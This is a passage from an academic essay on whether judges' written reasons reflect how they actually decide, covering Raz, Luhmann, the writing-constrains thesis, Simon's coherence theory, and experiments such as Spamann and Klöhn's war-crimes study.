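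Anderson points out that MacCormick was also addressing a political problem: how a liberal democracy can limit the discretion of its judges. MacCormick offered his account partly as a description of good judicial practice and partly as a recommendation. The recommendation is attractive because it gives judges an alternative to following their sympathies when the rules don't settle a case. But the reply to the pessimists depends on whether the tests rule out all but one decision, and recommending the tests cannot show that they do.

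### Doing what a reason requires

Raz drew a more general distinction, which applies to reasons of every kind, between *complying* with a reason and merely *conforming* to it. Hass (2017), in *The Methods of Normativity*, explains that people comply when they do what a reason requires because of that reason, and merely conform when they do it for some other reason. A driver who keeps to the speed limit because it is the law complies with the law, while one who does so to save petrol merely conforms to it.

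Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that conformity is enough because what satisfies a reason depends on its content. Someone who visits a sick friend out of boredom has still done what the reason to visit required. People may be more likely to do what their reasons require if they pay attention to them, which gives them a further reason to be guided by them. But this guidance is only a means to conformity, so the further reason disappears where something else works better. Raz himself observes that automatic processes that bypass reasoning often do work better. Hutcheson's trained hunch could be one of them.

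This suggests that judges satisfy the law when they reach the ruling it requires. Silveira reads Raz this way, relying on a postscript Raz added to *Practical Reason and Norms* in 1990. On this reading, someone who does what a norm prescribes by pure chance has done all that the norm requires. Silveira disagrees because he thinks a lucky result lacks justification.

Hass reads Raz differently, arguing that Raz does demand compliance with mandatory norms, including legal duties. On this reading, a person who obeys the law against homicide only because murder is immoral has reasoned incorrectly. Hass attributes this demand to Raz to criticise it, but if he is right about what Raz meant, the soundness view loses its best-known supporter. The argument for the view is still plausible for many duties, whatever Raz thought. For example, a creditor who gets her money on time has no complaint about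 why the debtor paid.

### Luhmann on lawyers and computers

Luhmann wrote *Recht und Automation* when German public authorities had just begun to use computers. In a chapter about how lawyers and machines should divide the work of deciding, he distinguishes the production of a decision from its representation. In the central passage, which Röhl quotes, he writes that a lawyer infers a legal consequence from the facts to present the result of his work, and that this inference is not a picture or model of what the lawyer did while deciding. He adds that the requirements of representation control a legal decision but not the process of producing it.

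As Röhl reads him, Luhmann thought that legal method had never been offered as a description of what goes on in a lawyer's head. The separate task of a statement of reasons is to present the result in a form that others can accept or challenge.

Röhl also quotes a similar thought from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom the main sign that people have applied a rule is that they can justify their behaviour by it when challenged. The welfare official would pass this test even though she didn't think of the rule about bank statements until she wrote her letter, so the test reveals little about how a decision was produced. Luhmann's claim differs from Wasserstrom's. Luhmann explains what reasons do in an administration, and one can accept his explanation without believing that sound reasons make a decision fair.

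Luhmann expected the computers of his day to make administrative systems more complicated and to require more planning. A computer could take over individual steps of a decision only if someone had first simplified them radically. This moved the difficulties from the daily work into the structure of the organisation, which was awkward for lawyers, who were used to dealing with problems one at a time after they had arisen. A lawyer who helped to plan a computer system had to imagine every possible future case as if it had already happened. Luhmann also held the authority responsible for what its machines decided, because it had programmed them.

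In such an office, much of the production of a decision happens before anyone applies. Suppose a planner decides that the computer should treat every bank statement older than three months as missing. The computer will refuse the man with the four-month-old statement however he behaves at an interview, so an official's dislike of him no longer matters. His letter can truthfully give the age of the statement as the reason. But the planner had some reason for choosing three months over six, perhaps to save money, and the letter won't mention it. The call for "justifiable AI" keeps the division between production and representation, because it is a call for results that someone can defend in law, whatever computation produced them.

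### One judge and two tenants

Two invented cases show the scope of the soundness view. In the first, a judge dislikes people with a certain regional accent. Mr Keller, who has the accent, owes a year's rent and has no defence. The statute requires the judge to evict him, and the judge does so with pleasure.

Ms Lind has the same accent and owes two months' rent. The statute allows the judge to suspend an eviction if the tenant is likely to pay off the debt. She has just found a job that would let her do so within six months, but she is on probation and could lose it. A reasonable judge could decide either way. This judge evicts her and writes that a job on probation is not secure enough. If he had liked the way she spoke, he would have suspended the eviction and written that she had paid reliably for six years and now had the means to catch up.

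Both tenants complain that they lost because of their accents. Proponents of the soundness view have a good answer to Mr Keller. Any judge who applied the statute would have evicted him, so he would have lost his home even without the bias. He can reasonably feel insulted, and the court has reason to worry about how this judge will treat the next tenant, but neither concern gives him a right to stay in the flat.

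The same answer does not work for Ms Lind, whose complaint was never that the reasons were bad. An appeal judge who reads the judgment will find the reasons sound, because the statute permits the eviction, the facts are correct and the risk of losing a new job is relevant. But the original judge could have given equally sound reasons for letting her stay, so an appeal judge who reviews only the reasons would approve either outcome. The appeal judge could not tell whether the original judge had weighed her prospects or disliked her accent, even though she might have kept her home without that dislike.

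This problem is hard to see in Wasserstrom's vaccine example because patients only need a vaccine that works. Suppose two vaccines do equally well in every trial, and a health minister buys the one that her brother's company makes. The patients have no grounds for complaint, but the rival manufacturer does. Ms Lind is in the rival manufacturer's position. She was competing with her landlord for a decision that could go either way, and she could expect the judge to choose fairly between them. Rolling dice, as Judge Bridlegoose did, would have been fairer to her because she would at least have had a chance of winning.

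Novak (2018), in *The (Ir)rationality of Judicial Decision-Making*, similarly distinguishes clear cases from unclear ones. He thinks intuition plays a part in both but determines the result only where the law is vague or has gaps. He therefore accepts a mild separation of discovery and justification and rejects a rigid one. His evidence comes from Jung's theory of personality types and the Myers-Briggs test, which is a weak basis for claims about how judges decide. But the distinction between clear and unclear cases doesn't depend on that evidence, because it follows from what the law permits.

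Someone who follows MacCormick could deny that Ms Lind's case is open. Courts need a general rule about tenants on probation, and second-order justification should show which rule is best. If that rule favours the landlord, she is in the same position as Mr Keller. If it favours her, the judge has made an error that an appeal court can correct. This is a good reply when the dispute is about what a statute means. But the judge in this case has to estimate whether Ms Lind will pay, based on her wage, her record and how reliable she seems in court. A general rule about probation won't settle that, and two careful judges may still disagree.

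According to Silveira, Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, argued that when people deeply disagree about a very hard case, they should ask whether the person deciding it acted responsibly. Silveira adds that Dworkin provided hardly any tools for finding out. Under Dworkin's proposal, how a decision was reached matters most when the arguments are least able to settle the case, which is also when a biased judge has the most freedom.

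### Reasons a judge may not act on

Raz's own theory helps to explain what the judge did wrong. As well as ordinary reasons for and against an action, he recognised *exclusionary reasons*, which Moore (2023) initially defines in *Requiem for a Concept* as reasons not to act for certain other reasons. Heuer gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Being a little tired is a real reason to stay at home, but the promise excludes acting on it. If the person turns up, she has kept her promise whatever her motive, even if she came only because she expected to enjoy herself.

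The judge who evicted Mr Keller resembles her, because he did what the law required for a reason of his own. Another of Heuer's examples is closer to Ms Lind's case. A parent promises to choose a school only by what is good for the child, ignoring the fees and the distance. If two schools are equally good for the child and the parent picks the nearer one to save driving, the child gets a good school, but the parent has still broken the promise, because it was about what would guide the choice.

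Like the promise about the school, a judge's duty to be impartial limits what the judge may act on, even when the law would allow either result. By this standard the judge also failed in his duty towards Mr Keller, although the failure did not cause him to lose his home. Conforming to the statute therefore makes an eviction lawful in substance, but it does not show that the judge was impartial.

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that nobody ever needs exclusionary reasons to deliberate properly. That would be a serious problem for Raz's general theory but a much smaller one for Ms Lind, because the law can forbid judges to decide cases by accent even if philosophers don't need a special kind of reason to describe the prohibition.

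### Appeal, consistency and rules about bias

Defenders of the soundness view can reply that a legal system does not have to rely on one judgment, since Ms Lind can appeal. If the appeal judges hear the evidence again and decide for themselves, the first judge's dislike of her accent no longer affects the result, unless they share it. But appeal courts often leave estimates of this kind to the trial judge and intervene only if the result was unreasonable or the judge made a legal mistake. A court that reviewed the case this way would uphold her eviction, and might also rely on facts that the first judge selected.

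Consistency is another safeguard. The judge wrote that a job on probation is not secure enough, so he should say the same to a tenant whose accent he likes. A lawyer who collected his rulings might find that he had suspended evictions for tenants with accents he liked when their wages and debts were much the same as Ms Lind's. That would be strong evidence, although gathering it takes many comparable cases, and a resourceful judge can usually find some difference between two tenants. It would also be evidence about how he reached his decision, since the lawyer compares the rulings to find out what moved him.

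Rules on recusal, which make judges withdraw from cases in which they might be partial, deal more directly with how a decision is produced. If the judge's brother owns the building, the judge should not hear the case, even if a fair judge would reach the same result, as in Mr Keller's case. Such rules generally require only a good reason to doubt the judge's impartiality, not proof that the brother would influence the ruling, which avoids an argument about what is going on in the judge's mind.

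Laws against discrimination prohibit treating a person worse because of, for example, ethnic origin, so applying them often requires establishing the actual reason for a decision. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her origin and later discovers that she lacks a qualification. The missing qualification may affect what she can claim, but it was not the employer's reason for rejecting her.

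These rules address Ms Lind's complaint better than a review of the reasons can, because they don't treat sound reasons as the only thing that matters. But they are hard for her to use. It would be easy to discover that the judge's brother owned the building, but the judge may be the only person who knows that he dislikes her accent. The judgment doesn't mention it, so she would need other evidence, such as an overheard remark or a large collection of his other rulings.

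## The view that having to write reasons shapes the decision

Frank believed that a judge who cannot find proper arguments for a conclusion will drop it, and Lautmann's judges thought about the text they would later write while they were still choosing facts and rules. If most judges work like this, the pessimists have missed that the duty to write reasons may change what a judge decides, even though the reasons may be a poor report of how the judge decided it. Posner (2013), looking back on thirty years as a federal appeal judge in the United States, thinks it obvious that nobody can separate writing opinions from making decisions.

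### Outcomes that nobody could defend

The duty to give reasons can affect a decision before anyone starts writing. Suppose Mr Keller, who had no defence, had come before a judge who pitied him and wanted him to keep his flat. She would know that she had to write a judgment and that the statute gave her no grounds for letting him stay, so she would evict him. She might never seriously consider the other result, and her judgment would not show that she had wanted it.

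Expecting to have to write reasons keeps decision-makers within the range of outcomes the law allows. This matters most when their sympathies favour an outcome outside that range. It does little for someone like Ms Lind, whose case could lawfully be decided either way.

German administrative lawyers, among them Hans-Heinrich Trute and Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, have discussed a stronger version of this idea, that the limits of representation set the limits of production. On this view, what officials can present as reasons limits how they can reach a decision. This goes further than Luhmann, who did not think that the requirements of representation control how a decision is made. The thesis is plausible as a claim about results wherever officials have to give reasons and somebody checks them, but it is too strong as a claim about everything that goes into a decision. The applicant's manner influenced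 the welfare official, even though she could not have mentioned it in her letter.

The legal scholar Christoph Engel took up the practical side of this thesis in *The Impact of Representation Norms on the Quality of Judicial Decisions* (2004). A legislature can prescribe what a judgment must contain, but it cannot usefully order judges to think in a certain way, because nobody could check whether they had obeyed. If having to write reasons limits how judges reach a decision, rules about the text are also an indirect way of improving the decision.

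### "It won't write"

American judges sometimes say of an opinion they are drafting that "it won't write". Alvin Rubin, a federal appeal judge, explained in 1981 that judges may read the briefs, study the record, decide to affirm or reverse, and begin the opinion, then find that they cannot justify the result they wanted in a way other lawyers would accept. The precedents may turn out to support the other side, or a step in the argument may be missing.

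Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, asks why writing should reveal gaps that thinking did not. One reason is that a thought can seem complete while much of it remains unformed. A speaker can rely on tone, gesture and a cooperative listener to supply the rest, but a writer has only the words. A writer can also reread a sentence as a stranger might. Posner observed that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, partly because the writer starts to wonder how readers will react.

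Oldfather takes a more exact description from the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. Inexperienced writers mostly practise what the two call *knowledge telling*, in which they retrieve what they already know and turn it into sentences. In *knowledge transforming*, writers move back and forth between working out what to say to the reader and working out what they themselves believe. For example, a writer tries to define a key term that readers will not understand, discovers that she has no clear idea of what it means, and has to rethink the point.

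This could easily happen to the official with the four-month-old bank statement. She writes that the statement is not "recent", then realizes the applicant will want to know what would count as recent. She finds no age limit in the rules and remembers that her colleagues have accepted older statements. The refusal now looks weaker than it did before she tried to explain it, although she has learned nothing new about the applicant.

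Oldfather thinks drafting seldom changes who wins. More often it changes the grounds for the ruling, which he argues are part of the decision. Ruling for a driver because he was not negligent is a different decision from ruling for him because the injured person was also careless, even though he wins both times. Later drivers and judges can rely only on the grounds. Oldfather concludes that in such cases the court has not finished deciding until it has finished the justification.

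That is a fair description of what an appeal court produces, but it makes the thesis easier to prove. If the grounds count as part of the decision, then any change to the text changes the decision, and no pessimist would deny that judges revise their texts. Ms Lind wants to know whether writing could have changed the *outcome*, which is whether she keeps her flat. On outcomes, the evidence from "it won't write" consists of judges' recollections, as Hutcheson's evidence did. Judges remember the opinions they struggled to write, but they have no reason to notice a wrong result when the opinion came easily.

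### Discovery during the testing

Wasserstrom had separated discovering a conclusion from testing it. Anderson thought testing was creative too, and drew on the Canadian philosopher and theologian Bernard Lonergan to explain how. As Silveira describes the scheme, someone with a practical problem first asks what to do, and an insight suggests a possible course of action. The person then asks whether to actually do it. Answering that takes a second insight, which Lonergan calls *reflective*, into how the facts of the situation, the proposed action and its consequences fit together. Anderson considered calling the first phase discovery and the second justification, but decided against it because the labels would have hidden the creative part of testing.

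Suppose Ms Lind's judge is inclined to evict her and is drafting the sentence about her probation at work. As he tries to say exactly what the landlord would risk if she lost the job, he realises he could suspend the eviction on condition that she pays an instalment every month. The landlord would then risk only a month or so of further arrears. The judge had not thought of this when he began to write, and he found it while looking for arguments against her.

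Anderson shows that discovery can continue while a judge writes. This doesn't establish how often it does, because, as Silveira points out, a judge who has already made up his mind and wants only supporting arguments does the same kind of mental work.

### The people who read the draft

On an appeal court, several judges usually decide a case together, and one of them writes for the majority. The federal appeal judges Alex Kozinski and Stephen Reinhardt have pointed out that for an opinion to serve as a precedent, the members of the court must agree on its wording as well as its result. A judge who agrees with the result can therefore still object to a paragraph. If the author cannot fix it, that judge may begin to doubt the result.

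A trial judge writes for readers who can reverse the ruling, at least for errors of law, and judges on a panel read each other's drafts. In both settings, the protection against a writer's inclination depends on the readers not sharing it. For example, three judges who all distrust tenants on probation will find little to correct in each other's drafts.

It also matters who does the writing. By Oldfather's figures, the federal appeal courts received 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003. They coped partly by deciding more cases with brief unpublished opinions or none, and most judges came to edit their law clerks' drafts instead of writing their own. A clerk told to affirm may struggle with the opinion for days before finding a way to justify the result, and the judge may never learn how hard it was. In 2004 an appeal court rebuked a trial judge for adopting as his own an opinion that one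 of the parties had prepared. The reasons in such a text may be sound, but the judge did none of the thinking that writing is supposed to require.

### Reasons that return in later cases

A published reason can also restrain its author because it will affect later cases. Schauer has remarked that lower courts pay more attention to the language of Supreme Court opinions than to their holdings. An appeal judge who wants to help a sympathetic bank must therefore give a reason that will also help the next, less sympathetic bank. If she dislikes that, she may look for narrower grounds or reconsider the result. The philosopher Uwe Peters sees a similar effect in ordinary life, where people who have explained themselves tend to act in line with the explanation afterwards.

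How much written reasons restrain later decisions depends on the institution. A judge can weaken the restraint by writing that a ruling depends on its particular facts. Several American appeal courts let their judges omit the opinion if they think it would have no value as a precedent, which removes both the restraint and the work of writing an opinion. The welfare office does not publish its letters, so the official has to be consistent only if she remembers what she wrote last month or a colleague compares the files.

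### Decisions that writing can spoil

Most people who believe that writing changes decisions assume that it improves them, though Oldfather doubts this. Psychologists have found that putting their thinking into words helps people solve some problems, such as a puzzle in which they must move discs between pegs in a fixed order. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates ran three experiments on framing effects, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. In all three, participants who wrote out their reasoning were less susceptible to these effects.

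But putting thoughts into words can also do harm, which the psychologist Jonathan Schooler calls *verbal overshadowing*. People who try to describe a face concentrate on the features they can name, such as the nose, and neglect how the features relate to each other, so they become worse at recognising it. Schooler also used puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. In one, a prisoner whose rope is half as long as he needs to escape from a tower divides it in half, ties the parts together and escapes. The solver has to realise that he unravelled it lengthwise. Participants who had to describe their thinking solved fewer of these puzzles, but describing it did not affect how well they solved logic problems.

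Sieck and his colleagues asked people to judge whether stories were analogous. Those who had to justify their answers in writing relied more on superficial similarities and less on the underlying structure. This finding is awkward for courts, because judges who argue from precedent constantly have to decide whether two cases are alike.

Oldfather therefore sorts decisions into three groups. Writing changes nothing in easy cases, and it helps in many others because the problem can be solved in logical steps. It may do harm where a judge has to balance many circumstances that are hard to put into words, as when deciding whether to grant a temporary restraining order. The judge may then give too much weight to whatever is easiest to write down, and feel more confident after writing it. Oldfather calls the research on written justification exceptionally thin and warns against generalising from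 the tasks it used, which are so remote from law. He also expects writing to do less harm than speaking, because writers have more time and can notice that they have left something out.

Ms Lind's case is one of the doubtful ones. A judge can easily write about her probation, but not about the way she answered questions about money. An experienced judge might have learned something from her answers but disregarded it because it was hard to put into a written judgment. However, the judge's dislike of her accent is just as hard to put into a judgment. Whether the pressure to use grounds that can be written down helps or harms her depends on what it leads the judge to disregard, and Hutcheson and Frank disagreed about that.

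### How the favoured result changes the evidence

All the mechanisms of constraint assume that the materials can resist the decider. A gap in the argument has to look like a gap, and a weak precedent has to look weak. The legal scholar and psychologist Dan Simon has given the best reason to doubt this. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, rejects both the rationalist picture, in which judges reason from premises to a conclusion, and the critical picture that opposes it. According to Simon, the premises and facts determine the conclusion and the conclusion changes them in return. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, set out the theory in its most general form. Applied to Ms Lind's judge, the process runs as follows:

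1. The judge takes in many separate elements, including her wage, her debt, the probation, six years of regular payments, the words of the statute and his reaction to her accent. Each has an initial strength, which comes from what he already knows, believes and feels.
2. His mind links the elements. Those that favour the same result strengthen each other, even if they have nothing else in common, and those that favour opposite results weaken each other.
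3. One result moves slightly ahead. A relevant fact may cause this, but so may the accent.
4. The leading result now affects the elements. The probation begins to look riskier and the six years of payments less impressive. These changes put the result further ahead, which changes the elements again.
5. The process stops when the elements fit together. Almost everything now seems to favour eviction, and the judge feels that he has understood the case.

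Simon and Read call this state *coherence*. They regard the process as normal and mostly useful, since people could hardly reach any conclusion from conflicting information without it. It produces bias only when something that should have counted for less, or not at all, gave one conclusion an advantage.

When the judge sits down to write, he relies on the considerations as he now weighs them. He writes that the probation weighed heavily with him, and by now it does. He has no trouble drafting his reasons. He believes every word, so he is not using a pretext, and an appeal judge who questioned him would find him sincere. The accent is now missing from his account, although it may have decided the outcome.

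### Quest against Smith

*Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) reviews the main evidence, which comes from experiments in which college students played judges in an invented libel case. An investor called Smith had posted a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not.

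Before the students heard of the case, they rated the same six points as unrelated questions about other people and companies, on a scale from −5 to +5. Later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. The case was evenly balanced, and 26 students found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Yet on a five-point scale, three quarters of them chose one of the top two levels of confidence that they had reached the best verdict.

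The students' ratings had shifted to fit their verdicts. The two groups had started with similar opinions, but those who found for Quest now agreed more with Quest on all six points, and those who found for Smith agreed more with him. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only two were significantly positive in the first round, which suggests that the students had seen the points as unrelated. Afterwards, 20 were significantly positive. A student who thought that Smith had acted out of spite now tended also to think that the internet resembled a newspaper, though neither belief supports the other.

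To find out when the change happened, the experimenters told some students to wait for a related verdict by another judge and to rate the points in the meantime. Most of the shift had already taken place. This counts against the theory that people weigh the evidence impartially until they decide and distort it only afterwards, to feel better about their choice. It also means the students' reasons were not rationalisations in the strict sense, because their views began to shift before they had decided, and the verdict and the reasons developed together.

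Later experiments also found the shift in students who had no decision to make. It appeared in those who had to memorise the case, before anyone asked them for a verdict, and in those who expected to pass the information on to somebody else. Expecting an audience did not make the second group more even-handed, as their shift was statistically the same as that of students playing judges.

In another experiment, the students' new opinions carried over to a different dispute. The experimenters described Smith as having a history of either constructive criticism or libelling companies, and most students decided for or against him to match. Their verdict affected whether they compared the internet to a newspaper, which in turn influenced how they decided a dispute over staff bonuses at another firm. A judge who is consistent from one case to the next may therefore be relying on an opinion formed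 only because it suited the first result.

### How far the coherence account reaches

Simon's experiments show that sincere and confident reasons can be partly a product of the result they support. They do not show that writing has no effect, since the students only rated arguments and never wrote a judgment. Passing on information is also a much weaker demand than defending a ruling to someone who can reverse it. And the experimenters had deliberately balanced the case so that either verdict was easy to defend, which meant that a student who leaned towards Quest never faced a statute that plainly favoured Smith. The experiments therefore do not undermine the example of the pitying judge in Mr Keller's case, but they do weaken Ms Lind's position.

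Real judges also work with material that is harder to reinterpret. Strauch, in *Rechtsprechungstheorie* ("Theory of Adjudication"), likewise describes judging as creating coherence, and accepts that judges establish the facts in the light of their legal assessment. But he insists that the decision must fit into the existing law, and that an appeal court must ensure this if the first judge does not. A judge can persuade himself that a tenant is unreliable much more easily than that a precedent contains a sentence it does not contain.

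Oldfather cites Simon's model in support of his own view, and the two do agree that the result and the reasons influence each other. They differ over what happens late in the process, when a judge with a settled impression starts to write. Writing constrains the judge if a missing precedent can still unsettle the result at that point, but not if he merely comes to think that the precedent mattered less than he had supposed.

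### What each side predicts

The two sides expect different results from an experiment in which officials decide identical files and only half the officials have to give reasons. Researchers have run versions of this experiment, some with judges.

| What the experimenter compares | If writing constrains | If writing only decorates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in files where the tempting result is hard to defend | Fewer officials choose it when they must give reasons | Equally many choose it |
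| The influence of an irrelevant detail, such as an accent | It shrinks | It stays the same |
| The text when the experimenter demands fuller reasons | It changes, and some outcomes change too | It changes, and the outcomes do not |

Simon's account mostly predicts the right-hand column, and also that officials in both groups will feel sure of their decisions. But a constraint could exist and still be hard to detect. If writing turns some refusals into grants and equally many grants into refusals, the overall rate will not change, so the experimenter should also check whether the accent matters less when officials write reasons. A file like Ms Lind's, where either result is easy to defend, may show no effect even if writing would have stopped an unlawful decision. Using professional judges could also make the two groups look alike, because someone who has written judgments for twenty years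 may reason as if they had to justify the decision in writing even when nobody asks them to.

Having to write reasons could change a decision without improving it. An official might grant a benefit only because her office has a standard letter for approvals and none for that kind of refusal. The timing of the requirement to write reasons would help to explain any change. If it changes decisions only when officials know about it before they open the file, they are probably avoiding results they could not defend. If it also changes the decisions of officials who have already formed a view, drafting the reasons must be changing some of their minds.

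## What experiments with judges show

Experimenters can find out what influenced a group of judges without asking them. They give all the judges the same case file but change one detail in some copies, and they assign the copies at random. If the two groups' rulings differ by more than chance would produce, the detail made the difference, whatever the judges write about it. The experimenters can then check whether the judges' written reasons mention the detail.

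### One general with two names

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal, adapted from a real case, at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had organised ammunition, fuel and pay for an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting the army's crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, and the only question was whether the law required such specific direction for a conviction.

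One of the two things the experimenters varied was which precedent each judge received. Some received one that defined aiding and abetting as help "specifically directed" at a crime, which favoured the general. The others received one that rejected this requirement. Neither precedent settled the case, because the first gave its definition only in passing and the second concerned an officer in the same army as the killers.

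The general also had one of two identities. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had told the trial court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped run a reconciliation commission. Remorse may affect a general's sentence, but it is irrelevant to whether he aided a crime.

Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the general, but the votes, all listed in the study's *Online Appendix*, suggest the opposite.

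| Judges who upheld the conviction | Precedent favours the general | Precedent favours the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat, who expressed regret | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Vuković, who expressed none | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

Vuković lost before 13 of 15 judges and Horvat before 7 of 17, a gap of 45 percentage points. The precedent made no visible difference. Nine of 14 judges upheld the conviction when the precedent favoured the general, and 11 of 18 did when it favoured the prosecution.

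Three judges seem to have ticked the wrong box, since the reasons they wrote support the opposite result. Correcting their votes reduces the gap to 40 points, which is still large. A more serious problem is that the study had only 32 judges. The true gap could plausibly be anything from about 15 to 75 points, and the study could easily have missed a precedent effect of 30 points. The study is therefore much better evidence that the general's identity mattered than that the precedent didn't matter. One sentence of the prosecution's brief also misstated the second precedent, but the brief then quoted it correctly, and none of the judges' written reasons repeat the mistake.

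The two generals differed in more than nationality and remorse. Vuković's allies had besieged Sarajevo, while Horvat's had besieged Mostar, a siege American judges may remember less well. The prosecution's brief against Vuković ended by urging the court to make a strong statement about generals at headquarters. Horvat's own brief ended with a plea on behalf of people whom history had forced into difficult decisions. One or more of these differences influenced the judges, but the experiment can't identify which, and some of the effect may come from good advocacy.

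### What the judges wrote

Two judges left the space for reasons blank and a third wrote only that there had not been enough time. The others discussed the wording of the statute, what the general knew, how much his supplies had contributed and what would follow if the court read the law broadly. Twenty mentioned the precedent. According to Spamann and Klöhn, none of the reasons mention the defendant's characteristics. This is right with one minor exception. A judge who upheld Horvat's conviction referred to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", but dismissed it.

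The judges also treated the precedent differently depending on the defendant. All five who discussed the prosecution's precedent in Vuković's case followed it, but only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did. Seven of the nine who discussed the precedent favouring the general declined to follow it, mostly because they considered its definition a passing remark. These numbers are very small, but they illustrate how a judge can cite a precedent at length without being influenced by it.

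Some judges reached their result through unexpected reasoning. Two who had Horvat's case accepted that the law did not require specific direction, which should have ended his appeal, but they acquitted him because they thought his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. His own lawyers had not argued this and had said the appeal depended on a single point of law. A judge who had Vuković's case did the reverse, writing that help did have to be specifically directed at a crime, and then inferring the necessary intent from Vuković's knowledge of the sniping, although the prosecution had conceded the point.

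Liu and Li studied such manoeuvres systematically in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019). They first confirmed in experiments with Chinese judges that legally irrelevant facts could influence rulings, then examined how the judges justified those rulings. The judges interpreted vague standards to suit the outcome, stretched or narrowed the range of cases to which a law applied, found or denied that one event had caused another, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. The two judges who acquitted Horvat on the ground that his help had contributed too little used one of these techniques.

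Even so, these experiments don't show which judges were biased. A gap of 45 points suggests that the general's identity decided the votes of at least 45% of the judges. The rest would have ruled the same way on either man, and their stated reasons may be accurate. The votes also don't show whether the affected judges knew about their bias. The data would be the same whether a judge disliked Vuković and hid it or sincerely came to find the prosecution's argument stronger, as Simon's account of coherence would predict.

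### When judges leave out the law

American judges may cite precedents freely, but China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small number of officially selected cases. In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the war crimes case to 48 judges in Zhejiang province. They added a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's acquittal of the real general on whom they had based the case, with the names changed.

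Of the judges who received the strong precedent, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the weaker ones. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, according to software that recorded which document was on the screen. Two thirds opened the precedent first, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

About a fifth of the judges received the strong precedent, so the 60% represents only about six people. Four participants also withdrew their answers after learning the purpose of the study. Still, the result is a useful correction to the pessimistic view, because the hidden influence was a closely similar case, which judges in most countries would be proud to have followed. The Chinese judges left it out because their superiors do not accept it as a reason. The American judges discussed precedents because their profession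 expects it, even though those precedents had no measurable effect on their decisions. In both countries, the written reasons matched what the audience would accept more closely than what had influenced the judges.

Such an omission can still harm the losing party. If a judgment does not mention the earlier case that persuaded the judge, that party cannot argue on appeal that the two cases differ.

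### Larger samples and a car accident

The same team extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues report that the judges again treated the two generals differently. The instructions for setting a sentence also included an arbitrary example of 10, 25 or 40 years, which shifted the judges' sentences towards that number. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, even though judges outside the United States could also receive the strong precedent. Its effect was probably smaller than either of these biases, and the data rule out that it was much larger. The Chinese result therefore may not hold elsewhere.

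A more ordinary case produced a different result. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. They had registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis to fit the results. They found at best weak evidence that the applicable law affected the rulings, and no evidence that sympathy for a party did. Perhaps an accident victim arouses weaker feelings than a general who jokes about the dead. The first study, with its 32 judges, may also have overstated the effect. Spamann took part in all four of these experiments, so an experiment by a team with no connection to him would be a useful check.

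Judges also resisted a bias that affected other people. Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, tested 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. On climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, the judges were as divided along cultural lines as the public. But when both groups interpreted a statute, only the public's answers followed their cultural values. A sample of 217 lawyers resisted the bias as well as the judges did, while 284 law students resisted it only a little better than the public. Interpreting a statute is a narrower task than deciding whether to believe a tenant, so the study offers little reassurance to Ms Lind. It does count against Frank's idea that a judge's whole personality affects every ruling.

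These results also raise the question of whether experiments with students, including Simon's, apply to judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law. The students did the opposite, as did a language model tested by Eric Posner and Saran (2025) in *Judge AI*. Students were more biased than judges in Kahan's experiment but more faithful to the law in this one, so one can't correct for the difference by assuming that students are consistently worse or better.

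### Why sincere people give the wrong reasons

Like judges, other people misreport what influenced their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but attributed their choice to the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

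Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments. Instead, people infer the causes from common ideas about what usually leads to such a choice, and an onlooker would often make the same guess. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the test was unfair, because experimenters compare many people while each participant sees only one version of the experiment. The objection also applies to the war crimes case, since a judge who read about Vuković did not read about Horvat and could not find out how she would have ruled on him. She is therefore not to blame for the error, but this makes her reasons no more reliable as a report of how she decided.

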